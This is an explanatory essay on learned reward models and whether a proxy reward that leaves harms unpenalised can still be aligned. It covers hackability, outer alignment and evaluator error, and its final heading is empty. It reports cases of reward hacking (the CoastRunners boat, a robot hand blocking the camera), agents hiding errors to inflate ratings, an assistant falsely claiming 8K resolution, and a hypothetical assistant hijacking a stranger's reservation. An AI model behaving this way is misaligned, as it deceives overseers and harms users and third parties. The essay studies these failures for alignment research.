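# Can a learned reward function be aligned with human intent when it fails to penalise harmful behaviour?

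## Reward functions, reward models and what designers intend

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function scores each action, and training changes the system to raise its scores. Designers have to express everything they want through that function. For a board game they can write it in one line, since anyone can check who won. Nobody knows how to write a complete reward function for "clean the office" or "give a helpful answer", so developers often learn one from people's judgements instead. The result is a reward model, usually a neural network that takes in a piece of behaviour and outputs a score. Developers use it to score behaviour that no person has looked at. Some of that behaviour may be harmful, and the reward model may not penalise it.

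### States, actions, policies and returns

The agent is the system that acts. At each step it is in a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and its surroundings then change to a new state. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which gives each available action a probability in each state. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the example of a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater on and off more or less at random. After many rounds it settles on something like "on below 70, off otherwise", because that earns more reward.

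Training aims at the total over a whole course of behaviour (a trajectory), and this total is the return. Many set-ups count later rewards for less, multiplying by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The policy and the environment both involve chance, so one policy can produce many trajectories. The goal of training is therefore to raise the expected return J(π), the average of G over the trajectories that policy π produces.

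The training algorithm compares policies only by that average. The thermostat's reward has no term for wear on the heater, so a policy that switches the heater every few seconds scores the same as one that switches it twice an hour if both keep the room equally warm.

### The vase and the racing boat

The modern discussion of such omissions dates largely from 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues) described a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, which the paper calls a negative side effect. A designer who thinks of the vase can subtract reward for breaking it, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption. They argued that a reward covering one aspect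 of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent trained on it may do serious damage for a tiny advantage at its task. They also expected side effects to be bad on average, since the present state of the surroundings may already reflect what people prefer.

Reward hacking is behaviour that satisfies the letter of the reward but defeats its purpose. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might shut its eyes. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a case from a real training run in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught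 fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

The two names overlap in the boat's case, since the fires and collisions did damage without reducing the score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "reward hacking" more broadly, for any case where optimising an imperfect reward leads to poor results by the standard the designer cares about. By that definition, the robot that breaks the vase is also hacking its reward.

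Among the remedies that OpenAI proposed was human feedback: a very small amount of it might have stopped the boat from circling.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Six months later Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that human feedback could train agents on fairly complex tasks at a tolerable cost in human time. Their starting point was that people can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write a formula for it or demonstrate it themselves. They asked for comparisons because people gave these more consistently than absolute scores. Their method runs three processes side by side:

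1. The agent acts under its current policy, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person marks which clip is better, or marks them as equal or impossible to compare.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

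The third process needs a link between scores and choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If the reward model gives clips A and B the total scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive this formula by assuming that the judge perceives the value of each option plus a random error, and picks the option whose perceived value is larger. The formula holds exactly if the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve). Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

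Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. This loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. If they pick B, training then raises B's score and lowers A's. Over thousands of comparisons, the model moves towards scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

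Comparisons can identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Adding 100 to both scores in a comparison, for example, leaves the difference between them unchanged. Zeng and colleagues note that in general no unique reward function fits the data best, unless one already knows the reward of some reference action. A score of zero therefore has no meaning on its own. A reward model fails to penalise an act when it scores behaviour containing the act no lower than similar behaviour without it.

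The method worked well in its first tests. With 700 human comparisons, agents on simulated robotics tasks performed nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips and land upright, a behaviour the researchers had no obvious formula for rewarding.

Language models use the same procedure with different objects in the slots. The state is the user's prompt, the action is the whole response, and the reward model gives one score to the finished text, usually without discounting. Developers commonly build the reward model from a language model, replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number. They then train the policy to maximise

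average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt and y a response that the policy π produces. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy π_ref, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The constant β sets how much that movement costs. The term is there because designers do not fully trust the first one: without it, Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may drift far from the earlier model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

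OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for preference training, and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Preference training is now one stage among several. Lambert describes recipes that add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from automatically checking the answer, for example to a mathematics problem. Developers still use learned rewards for qualities that are hard to quantify, and harmlessness was an early example.

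### True reward, proxy reward and missing scores

The true reward is the function that would express everything the designer wants. Nobody can write it down in full, but it is the standard for judging what training produces. The proxy reward is the function the agent is trained on. The score in CoastRunners is a proxy, and so is a reward model fitted to a million comparisons. Reward misspecification is any difference between the true reward and the proxy reward.

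A proxy reward function can give something the wrong score or leave its score out. Skalse and colleagues illustrate both with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose cleaning the rooms is truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3 respectively, and the proxy gives 1 for each. Every room has a score, but the kitchen's is too low, so the proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom higher than cleaning the kitchen alone (2 against 1), although the kitchen is worth more (3 against 2.5). Suppose instead that each room is truly worth 1 and the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic. The bedroom and kitchen scores are missing, so the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, although those two together are worth twice as much.

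A wrong score is harder to tell from a missing one when the reward is learned, because a neural network returns a number for any input. The score for a behaviour is wrong if people compared behaviour of that kind and the model still fitted badly, perhaps because they made mistakes or disagreed. It is effectively missing if nobody compared such behaviour and the number is extrapolated from other cases. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imagined robot whose designer thought only of grass and dirt paths. When the robot meets lava, its terrain classifier produces a meaningless reading, which leads to an arbitrary reward.

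Developers can look for wrong scores by testing the reward model on comparisons they held back from training. This test won't reveal a missing score if the held-back comparisons come from the same collection as the training comparisons, because the behaviour is absent from both.

An experiment by Christiano and colleagues comes close to isolating failures caused by missing comparisons. They gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training, when the agent was still playing badly. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and they played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The labels came from a program with access to the game's real reward, so human error cannot explain the result. The problem was which behaviour the comparisons covered. Comparisons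 can also miss relevant behaviour for several other reasons, and people can overlook harm in clips they do see.

### A courier and a garden

In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot can take the road, cut through somebody's garden, or stay in the depot. Its designers trained a reward model on comparisons between clips of road deliveries and clips of the robot standing idle, none of which showed a garden. The reward model learned to reward deliveries, and to reward quick ones more, so it gives the highest score to the garden route because it is a short cut. The damage is worth minus 20 to the garden's owner, and the designers would have counted it in full if asked.

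| Behaviour | Proxy return | Garden damage | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the road | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Cut through the garden | 10 | −20 | −10 |
| Stay in the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proxy gives exactly the right returns for the road and the depot, the two options people compared, so any number of further comparisons between them would confirm it. But it overestimates the garden's return by 20, enough to make the worst of the three options appear the best. The proxy return for the garden is 2 higher than for the road, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the reward model predicts that a person shown both routes would choose the garden 88% of the time. With the true returns, the formula gives almost no chance of that choice.

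If the robot cuts through the garden with probability p and otherwise takes the road, its expected proxy return is 8 + 2p and its expected true return is 8 − 18p. Training that raises the proxy return pushes p towards 1. Each increase of 0.1 in p raises the expected proxy return by 0.2 and lowers the expected true return by 1.8. Once p exceeds 4/9, the expected true return is lower than if the robot had stayed in the depot.

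The garden is an example of an unpenalised harm, meaning behaviour that the designers would judge harmful but that the proxy does not penalise. Can an agent trained on a reward with this kind of gap still do what its designers and users want?

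## What it means for a reward function to be aligned

The answer depends on how much of the proxy has to be right. Write J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) for the expected proxy return and expected true return of a policy π. Researchers have asked at least four different things of a proxy, listed here roughly from strictest to weakest:

1. The proxy is equivalent to the true reward if it ranks all policies the same way. For every pair π and π′, J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) exactly when J_true(π) > J_true(π′).
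2. The proxy is unhackable if it never reverses a ranking. No pair may have J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′), though one reward may give a tie where the other does not.
3. The proxy is outer aligned if every policy that is optimal under it behaves acceptably wherever people use the agent.
4. The proxy passes its tests if the optimal policy behaves acceptably in the settings the designers tried.

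*Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) defines "outer aligned" using two other terms. An agent is impact aligned if it takes no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic. It is intent aligned if the best possible policy for the goal it appears to pursue would be impact aligned, so an intent-aligned agent can still do damage by mistake. A reward function is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data", is intent aligned. Hubinger later told readers that this covers deployment as well as training.

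One reader pointed out that a weak robot built to win at chess just looks for good moves, but a stronger one might drug its opponent's tea. Defining alignment by optimal policies covers this case, because an optimal policy is what the best conceivable player would follow. Hubinger also granted that a reward may not be well defined over the whole world, and that the concept of outer alignment then starts to break down. For a neural reward model, outer alignment may therefore depend on extrapolated scores that nobody chose.

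### The courier under each standard

The courier's original proxy ranks the garden route above the road, although the garden route is worse under the true reward. The proxy is therefore hackable, and so not equivalent to the true reward. It is also not outer aligned, because the garden route is optimal under the proxy. But the proxy passes its tests if the designers tried the robot only on streets without gardens.

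Now suppose a stiff gate slows the robot, so the garden route earns 7 instead of 10. The damage is still 20, so the true return is −13.

| Behaviour | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Take the road | 8 | 8 |
| Cut through the garden | 7 | −13 |
| Stay in the depot | 0 | 0 |

The best policy under this proxy is to take the road, so the proxy is outer aligned as long as the robot always has a road to take. The proxy doesn't penalise damage to the garden, so the best policy avoids the garden only because that route is slower.

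The proxy also still scores the garden 7 higher than the depot, when it should score it 13 lower, so it is hackable. That error could matter during training, since a robot that starts out mostly idle can raise its proxy return by learning the garden route first. It could also matter after training, because the garden route becomes the best policy under the proxy if roadworks close the road. If the robot will sometimes meet roadworks, then the proxy was never outer aligned, however well the robot behaves on other days.

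### Which rewards are equivalent

Two reward functions can rank all policies alike without being identical. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a paper on methods that infer rewards from behaviour, gives the exact condition. The rankings agree if and only if some combination of three changes turns one function into the other:

- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
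- Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. If Φ measures closeness to the customer, the robot earns a little for each step nearer and loses it again for each step back. Over a whole discounted trajectory the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so no policy can gain from them.
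- S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

Leaving out a penalty is generally none of these. It raises the return of policies that do the harm, relative to policies that don't.

### Hackability and the cleaning robot

Designers might hope to meet a less demanding standard than equivalence, with a simple proxy that leaves things out but never reverses a ranking. Skalse and colleagues defined hackability to find out when such proxies exist. They set aside trivial reward functions, which give every policy the same return. A trivial proxy can't reverse any ranking, but it also provides no signal for training.

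Some omissions are safe, as their cleaning robot example shows. Suppose again that the attic, bedroom and kitchen are each truly worth 1, written [1,1,1]. The attic-only proxy, [1,0,0], reversed a ranking, so it is hackable. The proxy [1,1,0] leaves out only the kitchen, and it is unhackable if the robot makes a definite yes-or-no choice about each room. Whenever this proxy ranks one set of rooms above another, the higher set contains at least one more counted room, which is truly worth 1. The kitchen can add at most 1 to the lower set's true value, so the two sets may tie but their order can't reverse. Skalse and colleagues conclude more generally that an omission is safe if everything left out is, taken together, less important than any single thing left in.

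The same reasoning applies to harms. Suppose the garden route earned 8, as much as the road, but did damage worth 5 that the proxy left out. Its true return would be 3, still better than staying in the depot, so the proxy would not reverse the ranking of any two of the three options. But the garden would tie with the road for the best proxy return, and an optimal agent might take it. A proxy can therefore be unhackable on a short list of options without being outer aligned.

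The result for [1,1,0] fails when policies can be random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability one half and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans just the kitchen. The first policy has the higher proxy return (0.5 versus 0) but the lower true return (0.5 versus 1).

### Why randomness leaves no middle ground

Skalse and colleagues studied environments with finitely many states and actions, in which the robot may use any stochastic policy. They proved that in any such environment, two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable with respect to each other must be equivalent.

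The proof rests on the fact that expected return is linear in visit counts:

J(π) = Σ R(s,a) · F^π(s,a)

Here F^π(s,a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. These counts depend on the policy and the environment, and the reward function only determines their weights in the return. Each policy is therefore a point whose coordinates are its counts, and all policies with a given return lie on a flat surface.

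For the courier, which makes a single decision, the visit counts are just probabilities. Let p be the probability of taking the garden and q the probability of taking the road. In the variant where the garden earns 7,

J_proxy = 8q + 7p
J_true = 8q − 13p

If p is plotted on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical axis, policies with equal proxy returns lie on lines that slope down, and policies with equal true returns lie on lines that slope up. Wherever two such lines cross, some change in policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. For example, moving 0.1 of probability from the depot to the garden raises the proxy return by 0.7 and lowers the true return by 1.3. This reversal is impossible only if the two sets of lines are parallel, in which case the two rewards rank policies either identically or in opposite orders. Because the returns are linear, lines that are parallel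 in one region are parallel everywhere.

With the scores for the road and depot held fixed, the garden penalty therefore has to be exactly 20. If the designers set it at 19, a policy that takes the road 61% of the time and the garden 39% has a proxy return of 0.2, just above the depot's, but a true return of −0.19, just below the depot's.

Longer tasks complicate the argument, because choosing at random at every step differs from choosing once and sticking to it. A robot that picks left or right at random at each step of a hallway mostly moves back and forth. Skalse and colleagues show that small changes in action probabilities can move the visit counts in every available direction, so the argument from crossing surfaces still holds.

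The theorem also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best proxy return, and for the set of all nearly deterministic policies. In the courier variant, a robot that takes the road 99% of the time and otherwise stays in the depot has a proxy return and a true return of 7.92. If it spends the remaining 1% in the garden instead, its proxy return rises to 7.99 and its true return falls to 7.79.

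### What survives for finite sets of policies

The theorem needs a continuous range of policies. If the agent has only a finite list to choose from, such as all its deterministic policies, an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward nearly always exists. To prove this, Skalse and colleagues consider gradually changing the true reward into its negative. Every strict ranking of two policies must pass through a tie before it reverses. They stop at the first tie, where the reward has lost at least one distinction between policies but has reversed none.

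The original theorem required only that two policies have different visit counts, which is slightly too weak. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper on agents that plan using learned models of their surroundings, adds the missing condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. Suppose the courier can take the road, stay in the depot, or toss a coin to choose between them. The coin toss has visit counts halfway between those of the other two policies, so its return is also halfway between theirs under any reward function. A proxy can rank the road first and the depot last, do the reverse, or give all three the same return. If any two policies tie, all three do, and the proxy is trivial. The 2026 paper calls the slip a minor oversight, and most lists of policies meet the extra condition, including the road, the garden and the depot, whose visit counts form a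 triangle.

With those three fixed choices, the garden penalty only has to bring the garden's score down to the depot's or lower, so it no longer has to be exactly 20. The minimum penalty is 10 in the original example and 7 in the variant.

Language models sample their responses at random, so the result for finite sets of policies does not cover every policy they might learn. It can still be useful for comparing particular policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) compares only two, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal under the current proxy. Its method collects preferences between the two policies' behaviour and uses them to correct the proxy. Under idealised assumptions, including noise-free preferences, the optimised policy earns at least as much true return as the reference policy once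 the optimised policy stops changing. The proxy is then unhackable for that pair, though it may still misrank many other pairs.

### Is unhackability too strict?

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call the requirement "clearly too restrictive" in *Correlated Proxies*, and the courier with a penalty of 19 supports their view. Its proxy is hackable, but the policy that shows this is only 0.19 worse for the designers than leaving the robot in the depot.

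Skalse and colleagues conceded that their definition of hackability was "arguably too strict", mainly because it treats two kinds of error alike. The first is complex behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return. It makes a proxy hackable, but training is unlikely to find it. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. The second, which did worry them, is simple behaviour with the same mismatch in returns. An agent might learn it early in training, which would lead designers to trust the proxy, and then lose it as optimisation continues. They also stressed that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice.

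One possible remedy is to ignore small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a version of this idea for planning models, in which a reversal counts only if the difference exceeds a tolerance ε on both measures. If we apply the same rule to rewards with ε = 0.5, the courier's penalty of 19 passes. The variant with no penalty fails because it misranks the garden and the depot by 7 on one measure and 13 on the other.

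How much an error matters also depends on how training works. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) analyses policy gradient methods, the usual way of training language models by reinforcement learning. In the simplest case, an output gains probability at a rate that depends on how far its reward exceeds the policy's current average, multiplied by how often the policy already produces it. A wrong score is therefore mostly harmless if the policy almost never produces the output, or if the score is still below the starting average and the output isn't actually one of the best. Some errors help, because training can stall around a mediocre output that the policy produces often, and scoring that output too low pushes the policy towards better ones.

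Shang and colleagues also used this analysis to weight each mistake in reward-model tests by how much it should affect training. The weighted scores usually predicted a language model's performance after training better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

These results only partly justify leaving harmful behaviour unpenalised. The proofs assume a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. The bound for improbable outputs applies only below a probability threshold that shrinks exponentially during training. A harm that the model hardly ever commits at the start can safely go unpenalised for a while, but the guarantee weakens the longer training lasts.

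Laidlaw and colleagues instead define a reasonable proxy as a reward function whose scores correlate positively with the true rewards over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. This excludes absurd cases such as training on the negative of the true reward. The proxy is hackable if some policy that is optimal under it earns less true return than the reference policy. They tested the definition in five environments, including a pandemic simulator whose proxy left out the political damage caused by some decisions. That proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but training on it without restraint lowered the true reward from −12.3 to −29.6.

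Suppose the courier's reference policy takes the road 90% of the time and otherwise stays in the depot, for a true return of 7.2. Proxy and true scores match perfectly on everything this policy does. When the garden earns a proxy reward of 10, the optimal policy has a true return of −10, so the proxy is hackable. When the garden earns 7, the optimal policy takes the road and has a true return of 8, so the proxy is not hackable. Outer alignment gives the same verdicts in both cases, but it requires the optimal policy to be "acceptable" rather than "no worse than the reference policy". The two definitions can disagree in other cases, because a policy that does some harm may make up for it elsewhere and still beat the reference policy on average. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition of hackability in a training method that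 prepares the agent for the worst true reward the correlation allows.

Alex Turner has a more basic objection to the strategy of capturing what people want in a loss function, training an AI on it, and getting the AI to care about nothing else. According to CHAI's summary of *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), each step involves either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. Skalse and colleagues reach a related view of what rewards are for. Because learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, they recommend using them to produce a policy in a controlled setting and validating it before deployment.

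Outer alignment best fits the question of unpenalised harm. Equivalence and unhackability over stochastic policies both rule out nearly every omission, and a reward function may pass tests only because none took place near a garden. Outer alignment allows a proxy to leave a harm unpenalised or underpenalised, provided that no optimal policy commits it. In the original courier example, any penalty above 2 (the break-even penalty) would be enough while the road is open, although the damage is worth 20. But the standard describes optimal policies, and training may not produce one. Hubinger, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), distinguished the loss function that developers train a model on from the objective that the model learns to follow. If the two differ, an agent may pursue the wrong goal even though its reward was sound, which is one form of goal misgeneralisation.

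### Judging a reward by the user's expectations

The definitions so far assume that a true reward exists. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) starts instead from what the user expects the agent to do. Each expectation constrains how often the agent visits certain states. For example, "never enter the garden" requires a frequency of zero, and "reach the customer" requires a frequency above zero. The user chooses a reward whose optimal policies would meet every expectation if the user's beliefs about what the agent can do and how its surroundings work were true. The reward is misspecified if, in the agent's real surroundings, at least one optimal policy breaks at least one expectation.

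This is one explanation of why penalties can be missing. Suppose the courier's designers believed that the garden gate was locked. Rewarding fast deliveries would then be sensible, because they would expect the road to be the fastest route. They would see no reason to penalise cutting through the garden, which they thought was impossible. But the gate is open, so the reward is misspecified.

A user's false beliefs can also make the problem unsolvable. Mechergui and Sreedharan imagine an agent that presses one of two switches and then stops. One switch leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the user confuses the two. If the user thinks the left switch is safe, they will accept only a reward that makes pressing it optimal, and that reward sends the agent to the unsafe state. A reward that favoured the right switch would produce the outcome the user wants, but the user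 would reject it as a mistake. No reward function can both satisfy this user and produce the safe outcome. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense here to speak of a single true reward.

The example depends on attaching the reward to the switches. If the user could reward the safe end state, the agent would press whichever switch led there, and the user's confusion would do no harm. The theorem shows that unsolvable cases exist, but not how common they are.

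Mechergui and Sreedharan also give an algorithm for recovering expectations from a reward. Assuming the user's beliefs are true, it marks states that no optimal policy would visit as possibly forbidden, and states that every optimal policy would visit as possible goals. It then searches for a plan in the real environment that reaches all the possible goals and avoids all the possibly forbidden states, and asks the user questions only if it can't find one. In tests on small grid worlds, it needed between 1.4 and about 14 questions per problem on average, depending on the task, and its plans broke no expectations. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which asks no questions, broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average.

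In the courier example, the algorithm would mark the garden as possibly forbidden, because no optimal policy goes there in the world the designers imagine. The robot would take the road even though nobody had scored the garden, and if roadworks closed the road, it would ask before cutting through the garden. But the algorithm needs a full description of what the designers believe about the robot and its surroundings, including their mistaken belief about the gate.

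## How a learned reward comes to overlook harm

The courier's reward model failed to penalise the garden route because no comparison showed a garden. Reward models can overlook harm for at least four other reasons. Evaluators may be unable to see the harm, or may misjudge an action's consequences. They may prefer a clip because of what it makes possible later, and the reward model then learns to value the behaviour in the clip for its own sake. Or the reward model may respond to a feature, such as a confident tone, that merely tends to accompany good behaviour. More comparisons would help with only some of these problems.

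### Behaviour missing from the comparisons

Reward models for language usually end in a linear layer. Liu, Shi and Sun write the score as

r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y)

Here φ is a list of features that the network computes from the prompt and the response (4,096 of them in the model Mistral 7B), and η is a list of learned weights. Fitting η to comparisons means running logistic regression on the differences in features between the two responses in each pair. A feature with the same value in both responses cancels out, so comparisons give no information about its weight unless its value differs in at least one pair.

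Suppose the courier's designers want to score the ground it drives on. They have clips of asphalt, paving and gravel, with roughness 1, 2 and 4 and true rewards 9, 8 and 6. Comparisons between the clips fit the straight line r = 10 − roughness, if the arbitrary constant is set so that asphalt scores 9. The line gives the true reward for all three surfaces. A flower bed has a roughness of 3, so the line gives it 7, which is more than gravel. Its true reward is −13, because driving over it does damage of 20.

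Giving the reward model a second feature for plants doesn't solve the problem. Let p be the number of plants per square metre and w the weight on it:

r = 10 − roughness + w·p

The flower bed has p = 10, so w = −2 would give the correct score. But p is zero in every clip, so weights of −2, 0 and 2 all fit the comparisons equally well, while scoring the flower bed at −13, 7 and 27 respectively. Gradient training leaves w at its initial value, because each update to w is proportional to the difference in p between the two clips, which is always zero.

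The features of a real network overlap more than this. A network may use some of the same features to represent crushed flowers and broken crockery, in which case comparisons that penalise breaking crockery also lower the score for crushing flowers. Training therefore affects the scores for unseen behaviour, but no comparison has tested them.

A reward model can also extrapolate badly on a feature that the comparisons do cover. Dragan (2024) gives a hypothetical example in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk about safety work at Google DeepMind. If evaluators saw answers with up to two emojis and preferred answers with more of them, a straight line fitted to their choices would give an answer with forty emojis an even higher score. Dragan has the same worry about persuasion and power-seeking, since a little of either may help with a task that people approve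 of.

More data fixes a gap in coverage only if it includes the missing behaviour. Another million clips of asphalt and gravel would not change w, but a few comparisons between flower beds and gravel would lower it, because people would nearly always choose the gravel. The weight would only have to fall below −0.1, not all the way to −2, for the flower bed to score below gravel. Developers can synthesise some of the missing comparisons, but it is hard to know which ones to include. The designers in the lava example had no reason to think of lava.

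### Harm the evaluator cannot see

In an early experiment on learning from comparisons, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot learned to block the camera's view of the object with its hand, which looked like a grasp on video. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) recounts that the evaluators sometimes believed the hand was holding the object, and so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

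Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training does with feedback of this kind. In their model, the evaluator sees an observation o instead of the full sequence of states s. The evaluator then forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each sequence that might lie behind the observation, and compares clips by their expected return under that belief. Standard training interprets the choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. If each sequence always produces the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons training arrives at

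G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

where o is what the evaluator sees when s happens, G is the true return, and the sum runs over every sequence s′ that the evaluator thinks possible. An agent trained on G_obs learns to do whatever looks best.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software while the evaluator reads the log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so a silent log may mean that the installation failed or that the assistant never attempted it. Suppose, for illustration, that the evaluator assigns a 10% chance to a hidden failure whenever the log is silent.

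| What happens | True return | Evaluator's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeds | 10 | 10 |
| Installation fails and the error is visible | −5 | −5 |
| Installation fails and the error is hidden | −6 | −0.6 |
| Assistant does not try | 0 | −0.6 |

If half of all attempts succeed, an assistant that leaves errors visible has a proxy return and a true return of 2.5, while one that hides them has a proxy return of 4.7 and a true return of 2. Hiding errors remains the best policy under the proxy until the evaluator's suspicion of a silent log exceeds five sixths. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on their own version of the example, the agents switched from hiding errors to installing with errors visible exactly where the theory predicted.

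In deceptive inflation, the agent increases its proxy return, G_obs, by making the evaluator overestimate its performance more. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the agent gives up true return to avoid looking worse than it is, for example by printing long logs that the evaluator would rather not read. If no policy is optimal under both G_obs and the true return, then every policy that is optimal under G_obs shows at least one of these failures.

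The hidden harm may also fall on a third party. Dragan describes an assistant asked to book a table at a full restaurant. It breaks into the booking system and puts the user's name on somebody else's reservation. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up.

Collecting more comparisons does not help, because G_obs is already what unlimited comparisons produce. Developers could try to correct for what evaluators miss, and Lang and colleagues tested this in four small cases where they knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly. Standard training never found the best policy, while training with the correction found it in three cases, once by what they consider luck. The correction can fail because a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average value for the two. A reward function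 can therefore fit every comparison perfectly while greatly overvaluing success with errors suppressed and undervaluing success without suppression.

### Mistaken beliefs about consequences

Evaluators who see everything an agent does may still misjudge the consequences. The designers who thought the garden gate was locked made this kind of mistake, which is especially likely when the agent's output shapes what evaluators expect.

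In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping assistant. Each conversation involved three products, and only the assistant could see a table of their features. The customer asked questions, then bought one product or none. The customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for a product that failed to meet the stated requirement. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A larger language model played both customer and evaluator, and supplied 10,000 comparisons for training.

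When the evaluator rated conversations before finding out how the purchase went, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell, eventually below zero. In one conversation, the trained assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The customer was pleased with the answer when it was given, and the rating was collected at that point.

Liang and colleagues then simulated the outcome of each purchase and showed it to the evaluator before asking for a rating. With this change, satisfaction and true utility rose together. Even an inaccurate simulation can remove the incentive to mislead, because it doesn't use what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant can't improve the predicted outcome by exaggerating. Most of these results come from simulated customers, but a study with human participants also found higher utility and satisfaction with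 the second method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related experiment where feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate.

Evaluators can also misjudge how capable the agent is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, so an evaluator who assumes perfect driving will prefer it, and training may then send a mediocre driver along the cliff.

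Their simplest example replaces the roads with a safe action worth 0 and a risky action that leads to a later choice between winning and losing. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing −1. An evaluator who expects the trained agent to win 90% of the time values the risky action at 0.8. If the agent wins only 40% of the time, the risky action is worth −0.2, and the evaluator has taught the agent to choose the worse action.

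In one study, Dandekar and colleagues changed participants' preferences by changing what the participants believed the agent could do. They argue that evaluators should judge actions by what the agent will be able to do after training, instead of assuming that it will act optimally. More data can help in the special case where comparisons are unlimited and free of noise and the agent can learn any policy. Training could then produce a perfect driver, which would justify the evaluator's optimism. In the shopping example, more ratings of the same kind would repeat the same mistake.

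### Means scored as ends

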